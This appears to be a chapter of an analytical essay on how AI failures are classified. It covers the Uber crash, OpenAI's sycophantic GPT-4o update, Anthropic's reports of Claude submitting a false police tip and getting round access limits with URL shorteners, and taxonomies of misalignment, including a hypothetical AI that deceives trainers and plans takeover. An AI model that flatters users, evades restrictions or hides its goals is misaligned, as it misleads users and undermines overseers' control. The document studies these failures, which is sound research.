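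The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a full second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely, not merely to reduce its severity. So it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The software's strongest braking was 7 metres per second squared, so stopping would have taken

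19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

Even if the brakes had reached that strength instantly, the car would have been moving at about 17 mph at impact. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching full strength would have taken 1.4 seconds. With both limits, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the conflicting commands so that the two systems could run together.

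The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. It names her inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

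The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails. This is a kind of deployment feedback, because a system's good performance makes the person supervising it less careful. Uber rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera facing the operator, and about five months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

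| Cause | Would changing it alone have prevented the death? | Category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software never classified her as a pedestrian | Probably, if it had done so early and consistently | Perhaps data | Error established, reason inferred |
| No allowance for jaywalking | Doubtful, because the software also had to recognize a pedestrian | None of these | Design established, effect inferred |
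| Tracking history lost on reclassification | Probably | None of these | Design established, effect inferred |
| Braking delayed for one second | Probably not | None of these | Design established, effect calculated |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Probably | Deployment | Established, with simulations and track tests |
| Operator looking at her phone | Probably | Deployment | Established, with an estimate of reaction time |
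| One operator, rarely checked | Possibly | Deployment | Practice established, effect inferred |

The NTSB also lists the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors in the crash. The developers could not have changed either. But they could have allowed for jaywalking before this crash, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators trained for pedestrians who jaywalk.

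Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But by then Uber had changed how the software handled jaywalking, tracking history and emergency braking, so the simulation doesn't show which changes were necessary, or whether one alone would have been enough.

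### Why shares of blame can exceed 100 per cent

Four rows in the table have the answer "probably". Even if the operator's inattention caused the crash, the software's share of the blame isn't necessarily limited to what is left over.

Suppose that the driving software misjudges one crossing pedestrian in 1,000, that the operator is looking away 34 per cent of the time, and that an attentive operator always reacts in time. Suppose also that these failures are independent. With the Volvo's own braking off, there are 0.34 crashes per 1,000 encounters. Switching it on, with the success rate from Volvo's simulation, leaves 0.34 × 3/20, or 0.051. The three possible improvements, each made alone, have these effects:

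- The software never misjudges a pedestrian: 100 per cent fewer crashes.
- The operator always watches the road: 100 per cent fewer crashes.
- Volvo's braking stays on: 85 per cent fewer crashes.

These percentages add up to 285 because each crash counts once for every improvement that would have prevented it. So evidence that the operator's inattention was a cause is not evidence that the software wasn't also one. The percentages are useful for comparing remedies, but not for dividing up responsibility.

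### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thought had gone wrong in training and why its tests had not stopped the release.

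OpenAI trains its chatbots with several rewards, and the result depends on how they are weighted. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often informative, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

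A simple example shows how a useful extra reward can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.4w and 0.7 + 0.9w. The honest answer has the higher total when w is below 0.6. Above that, the flattering answer does, even though it still scores lower on the primary reward.

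Three days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating given right after an answer can't show whether the answer was good for the user a month later.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

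The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the training rewards. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would do well on both the training rewards and the test. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the answers by a different standard.

| Cause | Would changing it alone have prevented the harm? | Category | Evidence |
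|---|---|---|---|
| New reward from users' ratings | Possibly | Objective, though the ratings are also data | Change established, effect is OpenAI's early assessment |
| Primary reward had less influence | Probably | Objective | OpenAI's belief |
| Changes to memory and fresher data | Unclear | Deployment for memory, data for the rest | Changes established, contribution uncertain |
| No release test for sycophancy | Only if a bad result would have stopped the release | Evaluator error | Gap established, effect inferred |
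| Release despite testers' doubts | Yes, if OpenAI had held the update back | Deployment | Decision established |

OpenAI said it had used some of its existing tests of misbehaviour, such as those for deception, mainly to track progress and not to block releases directly. If it had also tested for sycophancy, it might not have been obliged to act on a worrying result. The company has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release.

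It is harder to say which of the training changes was necessary. OpenAI reported that each had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model too sycophantic. Suppose that sycophancy becomes a serious problem above a score of 10 and that three changes raise it from zero. If each adds 4 points, the total is 12, and undoing any one lowers it to a harmless 8, so each change was necessary. If each adds 6 points, the total is 18, and undoing any one still leaves 12, so no single change was necessary and fixing the problem requires undoing at least two.

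In both versions, a developer who tested each change separately would have found a harmless score of 4 or 6. OpenAI's account is consistent with both versions. To tell them apart, the company would have to retrain the model with each change left out in turn, and it doesn't mention doing this in its account.

The categories also depend on which outcome needs explaining. The model became sycophantic mostly because of its rewards, which the two-source account explains well. The public received a sycophantic model also because a test was missing and the company decided to release it. Epidemiologists avoid a similar confusion by stating what they want to estimate before they look for bias.

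### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by the company's Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
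- using services that shorten web addresses to evade limits on the tool Claude used to fetch pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It left out the organizations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems. This limits how far outsiders can reconstruct the causes.

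On 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, writing on the form, "I may have information regarding this case," as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports.

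Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the model submitted the tip, though the dates alone don't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

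Any one of three changes would have prevented the false tip. Anthropic could have used copies of webpages, so that pressing "submit" sent nothing, or screened the pages for sensitive forms. The model could also have recognized that it should leave the form alone.

We can only infer why the model went ahead. If training rewarded completed tasks and ignored their side effects, the objective was at fault. If no form on the practice websites had real consequences, the training data didn't distinguish harmless forms from consequential ones. Filling in any form would then have earned the same rewards as filling in only harmless ones, and the model might have learned to fill in any form, which would be misgeneralization. The instructions may also have contributed, since the model's job was to invent tasks and perform them. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the rewards, the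 practice sites and the instructions one at a time.

Claude's workarounds similarly required both a gap in the limits on its page-fetching tool and a model that would use it. Closing the gap would have prevented that workaround, but a model that tends to treat limits as obstacles might have found another. Training the model to stop at a restriction would be a more general remedy, if it worked reliably.

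| Cause | Would changing it alone have prevented the harm? | Category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on randomly selected real pages | Yes, for the false tip | Deployment | Task established, effect inferred |
| Live internet access during evaluations | Yes, for actions during those evaluations | Deployment | Follows from the actions themselves |
| Claude submitted the form or got round a limit | Yes, if it had stopped | Data, objective or misgeneralization | Actions established, reason inferred |
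| Gaps in technical restrictions | Only for that route | None of these | Workarounds established, effect inferred |
| Slow detection or reporting | No, because the tip had already gone | Evaluator error, if checks missed it | Dates established, reason inferred |

Faster detection could still have limited later harm by letting Anthropic warn the police sooner and change its evaluations before other models did something similar. Slow detection was one cause of the delay, which was a separate problem for the police.

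### A defence of the two-source account

A defender can fairly object that much of this is irrelevant, because Christian was describing how machine-learning systems go wrong. Uber's rule for discarding tracking history was a design choice, a phone is not part of a driving system, and a badly chosen test page is little evidence of how a model learned. Every complicated machine has faults in its engineering and supervision, and it would be odd to criticize a theory of learning for not explaining why nobody reviewed a camera recording.

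On this view, the account should cover only the learned part of a system, and it does quite well there. The GPT-4o case fits best, because OpenAI's explanation is mainly about rewards. Uber's classification error may have come from the training data. The cause of Claude's behaviour is less clear, but data and objective are both plausible.

The defence is good, but it gives up the strong form of the account. It also makes the account depend on how engineers build a system. Suppose Uber had trained a neural network to predict where people would walk, using only examples of people at crosswalks. The car might then have failed to anticipate a jaywalker in the same way, but the cause would have been missing data. The narrower account would cover that failure but not the real one, even though the gap in what the car could anticipate was the same. As developers replace more hand-written rules with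 learned behaviour, the narrower account will cover more failures.

The best remedy is sometimes outside the learned part of the system. The NTSB accepts that experimental driving software will make mistakes, and says that the danger depends on the safeguards around it. A working backup or an attentive operator would probably have prevented this death, even without a perfect classifier.

### What case reports can establish

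The Uber case shows that deployment can cause a fatal failure, since a standard safety feature that Uber had switched off would probably have prevented the crash. This one case is enough to refute the claim that every failure comes from the training data or the objective, but it does not show how common deployment failures are.

Case reports are also a skewed sample. The NTSB investigated the Uber crash because somebody died, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish about their own products. In the earlier arithmetic, the operator is looking away in 34 per cent of encounters but in every crash, because an attentive operator always prevents one. Somebody who read only crash reports would therefore greatly overestimate how often operators look away, and reading more reports would not correct this selection bias.

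A category may include real failures even if the reports contain no examples of it. Neither the NTSB nor OpenAI describes retraining a model with a different seed or learning method, so they could hardly have identified inductive bias as a cause. Similarly, OpenAI's pre-release evaluations missed sycophancy partly because none of them specifically measured it.

Even a deliberate search can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes separate incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic found three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, it discovered that the scan had missed some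 transcripts with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude would not have reviewed a failure that left no signs of internet access.

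## Longer lists of failure types, and whether people agree in using them

In the Uber, GPT-4o and Claude cases, many of the causes fell under deployment or under none of the headings. Researchers have proposed longer lists that can cover more of these causes, but a longer list also gives people more ways to disagree about where a failure belongs.

### What the longer lists add

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from society. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or design decisions. Emergent bias appears only when people use the system, for example because they differ from the users its designers had in mind. Friedman and Nissenbaum called a system biased only if it discriminated systematically and unfairly, so many ordinary errors fall outside their scheme.

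Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" for any departure from a standard, whether statistical, moral or legal. They list five sources. The first two are the training data and the algorithm's focus, meaning which information it uses. The third is the algorithm's processing, which includes inductive bias that developers often introduce on purpose, for instance to stop a model from fitting noise. The last two are transfer context, when people use a system outside its intended setting, and interpretation, when a user or another program misreads the output.

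Whether a failure belongs to the first or fourth source can depend entirely on what the developers intended. A car that learned to drive only in the United States would drive badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. This is transfer context bias if its developers meant it only for American roads, but Danks and London say it is arguably training data bias if they meant it for the whole world. The car, the data and the crash could be identical in both cases. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they haven't specified the population they are studying.

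Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, organize their list by the stages of building and using a system:

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world itself leads to harm, even with perfect data | Models learn stereotypes about nurses and engineers from text |
| Representation bias | The sample has too little of some group | About 45 per cent of ImageNet photographs come from the United States and 1 per cent from China |
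| Measurement bias | A recorded variable is a poor stand-in for the real one | Arrests stand in for crime |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | General language tools misread tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago |
| Learning bias | The objective or training method widens gaps between groups | Pruning does more damage to rare cases |
| Evaluation bias | The test doesn't represent the people the system will serve | Face benchmarks contain few dark-skinned women |
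| Deployment bias | People use the model for a different problem | Courts use a prediction of future crime to help set sentences |

The first three would all count as bad data in the two-source account, but they need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague has a model that rarely rates women as suitable for a job. He also collects more examples of women, but his model doesn't improve, because suitability is still measured by the ratings of people who underrate women.

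An earlier version of the list, Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), had six sources. Suresh and Guttag later added learning bias, citing Hooker's argument that bias is not only a data problem. The longer list therefore divides data into three parts but puts the objective and the rest of the learning process in one category.

A more recent taxonomy, posted on the forum LessWrong, subdivides outer and inner misalignment instead. It has two outer types. In capabilities-based misalignment, rewards for ability override the training meant to align the system. In volition-based misalignment, the feedback doesn't reward what the developers intended, perhaps because graders make mistakes. The five inner types are:

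- Precocious: partway through training, the model acquires a bad goal and hides it to avoid correction.
- Perfect-correlate: the model pursues something that always accompanied the real objective in training.
- Gradient: the signal that updates the weights is itself skewed.
- Overfit: the model's abilities carry over to new situations but its goals don't.
- Underfit: the model misbehaves even in situations like those in training.

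The CoinRun agent is an example of both perfect-correlate and overfit misalignment, and the taxonomy allows such overlaps. Readers also disagreed about where to divide outer from inner misalignment. One considered gradient misalignment a type of outer misalignment. The taxonomy's author replied that the placement wasn't obvious, but chose "inner" because a skewed signal makes the AI depart from its objective. The author also said that any failure to generalize could be described as a failure to specify the right training, which would make every inner failure an outer one.

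The following table shows roughly where the categories of each list belong. Some of the placements are debatable.

| List | Data | Objective | Learning method | Evaluator | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Preexisting | Preexisting | Technical | None | Emergent |
| Danks and London | Training data | None | Focus, processing | None | Transfer context, interpretation |
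| Suresh and Guttag | Historical, representation, measurement | Learning | Aggregation, learning | Evaluation | Deployment |
| LessWrong taxonomy | Overfit | Capabilities-based, volition-based | Precocious, perfect-correlate, gradient, overfit, underfit | Volition-based | None |

Every list has a category for the learning method, which the two-source account lacks. But a longer list doesn't necessarily include everything in the shorter one. Danks and London have no category for a bad objective, so the soccer robot that vibrated next to the ball would have to go under processing, although its learning algorithm worked as it should. The LessWrong taxonomy has no category for the Uber operator's phone use. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model's decisions affect the data people collect next, but they don't list this loop as a separate source.

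### Two scenarios and one inconsistency

Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization* and of DeepMind's paper on the "two possible sources", presented two scenarios to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, developers train an AI to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Human programmers merge the useful ones, and the AI gets a reward for each merge. The programmers never misjudge a request during training. Once in use, the AI imprisons people and forces them to merge useless code all day.

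The second scenario has the same training, again with no misjudgements. But it adds that the AI noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to trick the programmers, while already planning to take over the world and imprison people.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner. Shah argues that the two answers can't both be right, because the second scenario is the first with more details. Someone who is certain that the second is inner and 99 per cent sure that the first is outer can give at most a 1 per cent chance that those details are true of the first. Shah expects most people to find them reasonably likely.

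Shah considers several explanations. People may say "outer" when a story mentions only the training process and "inner" when it describes what the model was thinking. This fits the answers, but such a distinction can't separate failures, because most involve both a training process that produces a bad model and a bad model that reasons its way to harm. People may also use "inner" to mean deliberate deception, though that should have made the first scenario ambiguous. Or they may have assumed that Shah had told them everything relevant, so if a story didn't mention deception, none had occurred. Shah finds this plausible but would bet against it, because researchers often describe what an AI does without knowing how it reasons.

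The readers who commented on the quiz didn't agree either. One said the first scenario was ambiguous but much more likely to be an outer failure, which is a consistent view. Shah would be surprised if more than one person in the original group held it. Another reader called both scenarios inner failures, because the AI never received a reward in training for behaviour the programmers didn't want. A third thought each scenario was a failure of both kinds. The quiz was informal and tested quick reactions, and Shah reports that people soon changed their minds when they discussed it.

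Better definitions help only partly. If the category depends on the designers' objective, the failure is inner if that objective was useful code and outer if it was the probability of a merge, and someone has to decide which it was. Another definition depends on whether the feedback given during training was bad. It wasn't bad in either scenario, so both failures are inner. But when some of the feedback is bad and the model also generalizes badly, someone has to decide how many wrong judgements make the failure outer. Shah's third option is to look for the primary cause, as in Ngo's Framing 1.5, but often there isn't a single root cause.

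Shah concludes that people shouldn't sort failures into outer and inner, and that the terms are more useful for dividing up a plan in which developers define good feedback, find a way to provide it, and deal with how the model generalizes. One commenter made a related objection to the first definition. The rewards that developers would have given in situations that never arose in training had no effect on the model, so they can't explain why it failed.

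Even specialists who try to start from the same definition can end up with different ones. John Wentworth took a definition of outer alignment from Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term, and argued that it makes any failure caused by distribution shift an outer alignment failure. Hubinger replied that the definition concerned only the objective and assumed unlimited data, so a model that deceives its developers is always an inner alignment failure.

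*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* proposes listing every cause of a failure instead of choosing one category for it. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers needed a ramp, and the hiders learned to throw it out of the play area. People usually blame the reward, but the simulated physics that made the throw possible was also a cause.

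For CoinRun, the essay suggests three possible gaps: the training levels, the learning algorithm and a reward with no bonus for speed. The third is doubtful because, in training, the fastest route to the coin was also the fastest route to the end of the level, so a speed bonus would have favoured both goals equally. Someone still has to check whether closing a gap would have prevented the failure. A commenter objected that root causes don't help with planning, because they don't divide the problem into parts that researchers could solve one by one until the whole was solved.

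### Agreement beyond chance

The researchers who took Shah's quiz largely agreed, even though their answers were inconsistent. A proper measure of agreement has to allow for chance, since two people who guess will sometimes choose the same category.

Suppose two coders classify 100 failures as "data" or "objective". They agree on 70, and each says "data" 60 times. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both say "data" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of cases and both say "objective" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. They would therefore agree 52 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

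kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa can fall while agreement rises. If each coder labels 90 of 100 failures "data", chance agreement is 82 per cent, so coders who agree on 86 of the 100 have a kappa of only 0.22. They have shown little ability to tell the two categories apart, though they may be very good at recognizing ordinary data problems.

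### Failures in teams of AI agents

Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 in 2025 for MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of language-model agents. It has 14 types in three categories: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. Six expert annotators helped develop it from more than 200 tasks in seven popular systems.

That is very high agreement, but the researchers developed the taxonomy through repeated studies of whether annotators agreed. The result shows that people can apply these categories consistently after working out the definitions together. It is weaker evidence that newcomers would agree when classifying failures in a different system.

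Later researchers have found cases that don't fit one category. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failures in teams of forecasting agents against the MAST taxonomy. Two matched a type in MAST. In the third, agents trying to reach a consensus settled on a midpoint, a failure that "does not map cleanly to a single MAST entry".

The categories also overlap heavily. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports using a language model to apply MAST to conversations between agents. The model marked 88.2 per cent of conversations with a specification or design failure, 67.8 per cent with a coordination failure and 58.8 per cent with a verification or termination failure. It therefore marked each conversation with an average of more than two of the three categories.

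The same researchers then tested a training method meant to improve collaboration. Coordination failures fell by 5.8 percentage points and verification failures by almost as much, 5.3 points, while specification failures hardly changed. The categories helped to show which failures the training barely affected, but they didn't separate its effect on coordination from its effect on verification.

In October 2026, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* presented a larger taxonomy, with 26 specific types of failure found in 3,211 failed runs. The types are grouped into 11 categories and then into 6 broader ones. A random sample of 50 runs contained all the categories at the two upper levels and about 81 per cent of the specific types. A sample of 500 contained about 95 per cent of the types, and finding every type took the full set. This suggests that the broad categories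 are fairly stable. But the samples came from the same labelled runs as the full taxonomy, so they couldn't reveal a kind of failure that had no label.

Agreement is also hard to measure for rare types. If two coders each apply a label such as "sycophancy" to one failure in 100, they will agree by chance on whether it applies about 98 per cent of the time. A useful estimate of kappa for that label would require many more runs than one for a broad category.

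Agreement can be much lower than Cemri and colleagues found, even among experts. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had grounded what they told each other, for instance by confirming a count before relying on it. Their agreement was 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

*MAESTRO* (2026) found that language-model judges also sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong, even when given the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure. In its experiments with teams of agents, about 75 per cent of failures were answers that looked plausible but were unusable, with no error message. A final answer often contains too little information to identify the step that caused the failure.

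People who classify public incidents usually have even less information. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor's scheme for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, covers a system's goal, its methods and the technical cause of its failure. Coders can nearly always identify the goal, but outsiders seldom know the exact cause, so experts have to infer it. Two experts may therefore agree on a cause only because they made the same guess from the same news story.

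### How well epidemiologists agree

Epidemiologists have more experience with this problem, because reviewers of medical research routinely rate how much bias may have affected each study. One of their tools, ROBINS-I, is for studies that compare treatments without assigning them at random. Reviewers consider seven kinds of bias, including confounding, selection of participants and measurement of outcomes. They rate the risk as low, moderate, serious or critical, or say they have no information.

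*Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* (Saadi, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) compares ROBINS-I ratings of the same outcomes in 171 studies, each rated by more than one published review. The reviews gave the same overall rating 63.0 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.404.

| Kind of bias | Same rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | 60.5% | 0.396 |
| Selection of participants | 58.6% | 0.285 |
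| Classification of treatments | 60.5% | 0.274 |
| Missing data | 54.9% | 0.222 |
| Measurement of outcomes | 55.6% | 0.131 |
| Overall | 63.0% | 0.404 |

Reviewers agreed equally often about confounding and about the classification of treatments, but kappa was lower for classification. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 35 per cent for confounding and 46 per cent for classification, so the same observed agreement exceeds chance by less for classification.

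These figures are disappointing because each published rating was probably already a consensus between two reviewers, which should make ratings more stable. The tool is hard to use, which partly explains the low agreement. Saadi and colleagues cite a study in which rating a single paper took as long as seven hours at first, and three hours after practice. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply RoB 2, the corresponding tool for randomized trials, and also found low agreement.

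Training helps reviewers agree. Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues, in *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability*, had seven reviewers from six centres use ROBINS-I before and after receiving training and written guidance. Agreement between individual reviewers improved for every kind of bias except the classification of treatments, where it fell from moderate to slight. The average time per study fell from about 48 minutes to 36. The same reviewers took part both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

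The comparison with AI failures is imperfect because ROBINS-I reviewers rate how serious each kind of bias is, while MAST's annotators decide which failures occurred. The kappa that Saadi and colleagues used also treats a disagreement between "serious" and "critical" the same as one between "low" and "critical". Low agreement on these ratings therefore doesn't prove that epidemiologists would disagree about whether a given bias was confounding or selection. But it shows that decades of work on the categories haven't made them reliable in everyday use.

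### Agreement on a poor classification

High agreement doesn't show that a classification is good. If coders sorted AI failures by the day of the week they happened, their kappa would be close to 1, but the categories wouldn't explain the failures or suggest remedies. A two-part list could also get high agreement if coders had to call every failure "data" unless the developers had written down an obviously faulty reward. The coders would then agree on the wrong label for many failures that came from the learning method or from deployment.

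A simpler tool can also improve agreement without making the ratings correct. Keezer's *Data for: Inter-rater reliability of risk of bias tools for non-randomized studies* describes a comparison in which tools from the American Academy of Neurology, which have fewer and simpler criteria, produced some of the highest agreement between raters. But those raters agreed only moderately with the academy's original ratings. Where the two sets of ratings differed, at least one had to be wrong, and both may have been.

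Coders can disagree even when the categories are good, because they may lack training or the reports may leave out facts they need. In Suresh and Guttag's example of a hiring model that rejects women, two coders who saw only the rejections could reasonably disagree about whether the sample or the labels caused them. The distinction would still be worth making, because collecting more examples of women would help if the problem was the sample but not if it was the labels.

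## Classifying failures by causal graph

With a causal graph, coders can mark where the process went wrong instead of choosing a heading for each failure from a list. Epidemiologists use causal graphs this way when they separate confounding from selection bias.

### One graph for training and use

A simple graph for a trained AI system has five parts:

- World → examples ← selection rule. Some rule, deliberate or not, determines which parts of the world end up in the training data.
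- Outputs → judgements ← evaluator. An earlier version of the model produces outputs, and the evaluator marks them.
- Examples, judgements, written objective and learning method → model. The written objective is any loss or reward that the developers specified by hand.
- Model → behaviour ← setting. The setting includes the users, the other software and anyone supervising.
- Behaviour → world at the next time step, where the process starts again.

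The candidate categories have these places on it:

| Category | Place in the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sampling | Selection rule → examples | Every cow in the photographs stands on grass |
| Bad written objective | Written objective → model | A soccer robot earns points for touching the ball |
| Evaluator error | Evaluator → judgements | A checker accepts any answer containing "python" |
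| Faulty setting | Setting → behaviour | Uber switches off the Volvo's own braking |
| Deployment feedback | Behaviour → world → examples → model | A bank's high interest rates cause defaults |
| Inductive bias | No arrow of its own | Gradient descent prefers small weights |
| Goal misgeneralization | No arrow of its own | An agent runs past the coin |

Deployment feedback can also run from behaviour to the next selection rule. In the policing model, patrols affect which crimes enter the records but not the crime rates, so filtering the records works there, although it would not help the bank.

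Drawing the arrows can also show a connection that a list leaves out. In the GPT-4o case, a list puts the new reward under "objective" and the A/B test under "evaluator". A graph also shows their common cause, users' liking for agreeable answers.

Inductive bias is harder to place. An arrow means that one variable depends on another, but leaves out how. In symbols,

model = f(examples, judgements, written objective, learning method)

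The arrows show the inputs to f, but inductive bias is a property of f itself. In the two-weight example, two learning methods reached different solutions with the same examples and the same graph. The graph has a node for the learning method, so it can represent a switch from one method to another, which the two-source account leaves out. But it doesn't show which solution either method tends to reach.

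Goal misgeneralization involves several parts of the graph at once. In CoinRun, the selection rule put every coin at the far right during training, f learned to run right, and the coin was elsewhere in the new setting.

### Incentives in causal influence diagrams

Some graphs also represent what a system stands to gain. In causal influence diagrams, which Friedl and colleagues used for their theorems about honest answers, the reward is a form of utility, the quantity that the system maximizes. An arrow into a decision means that the system has that information when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work out what such a diagram implies about a system that makes a single decision as well as possible. For any variable X, they define four properties:

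- Value of information: the system could do better if it observed X before deciding.
- Response incentive: every optimal way of deciding reacts to changes in X.
- Value of control: the system could do better if it could set X.
- Instrumental control incentive: the system's influence on X affects how much utility it gets.

They prove a graphical test for each. The test for an instrumental control incentive is the simplest, because it requires only a path along the arrows from the decision through X to the utility.

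One example is a program that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Suppose the program shows a user 100 posts. If they are all neutral, the user clicks on 20. If they are all polarizing, the user clicks on 10 per cent of the first 20, by which point their opinions have shifted, and on 30 per cent of the other 80. That makes 2 + 24 = 26 clicks, so a program that maximizes clicks will polarize the user.

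The diagram suggests a remedy: cutting the path that runs through opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The program would then get credit for 10 predicted clicks from polarizing posts and 20 from neutral ones. The remedy fails if the separate model learns from clicks that earlier posts influenced, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

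In the other main example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the assumed causal diagram, race affects which school people attend, the school affects their grades, and gender affects neither. An optimal predictor therefore responds to race through the school, even though it never observes race, but it need not respond to gender. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the response to race, but would probably also make the predictions less accurate, because the school helps predict grades.

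A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not that a particular system has it, or how strong it is. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier version of the theory defined incentives too broadly because it included events that the system could not bring about. The recommender, for instance, would benefit from choosing the user's original opinions, but it has no way to change them. Everitt and colleagues add that the analysis requires knowing the causal relationships, though designers often know many of them because they built the system.

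These diagrams also leave out inductive bias. Friedl and colleagues describe an assistant that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the training reward, which explains why they can't directly reward a true answer about sunshine. But an assistant that reports its own best guess and one that imitates the developers can have the same diagram. The training algorithm, which Friedl and colleagues count as part of the developers' strategy along with the data and the objective, may determine which of the two assistants the developers get.

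*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses a causal graph to sort the motives that training might produce. In its example, a coding agent earns reward by passing tests and pleasing a reward model. Reward increases the influence that the motive behind the behaviour will have once the agent is in use. "Fitness-seekers" want that influence, or something just before it in the graph, such as reward. "Schemers" want something after it, such as long-term power. "Kludges" combine several motives from further back, such as passing tests and sounding agreeable.

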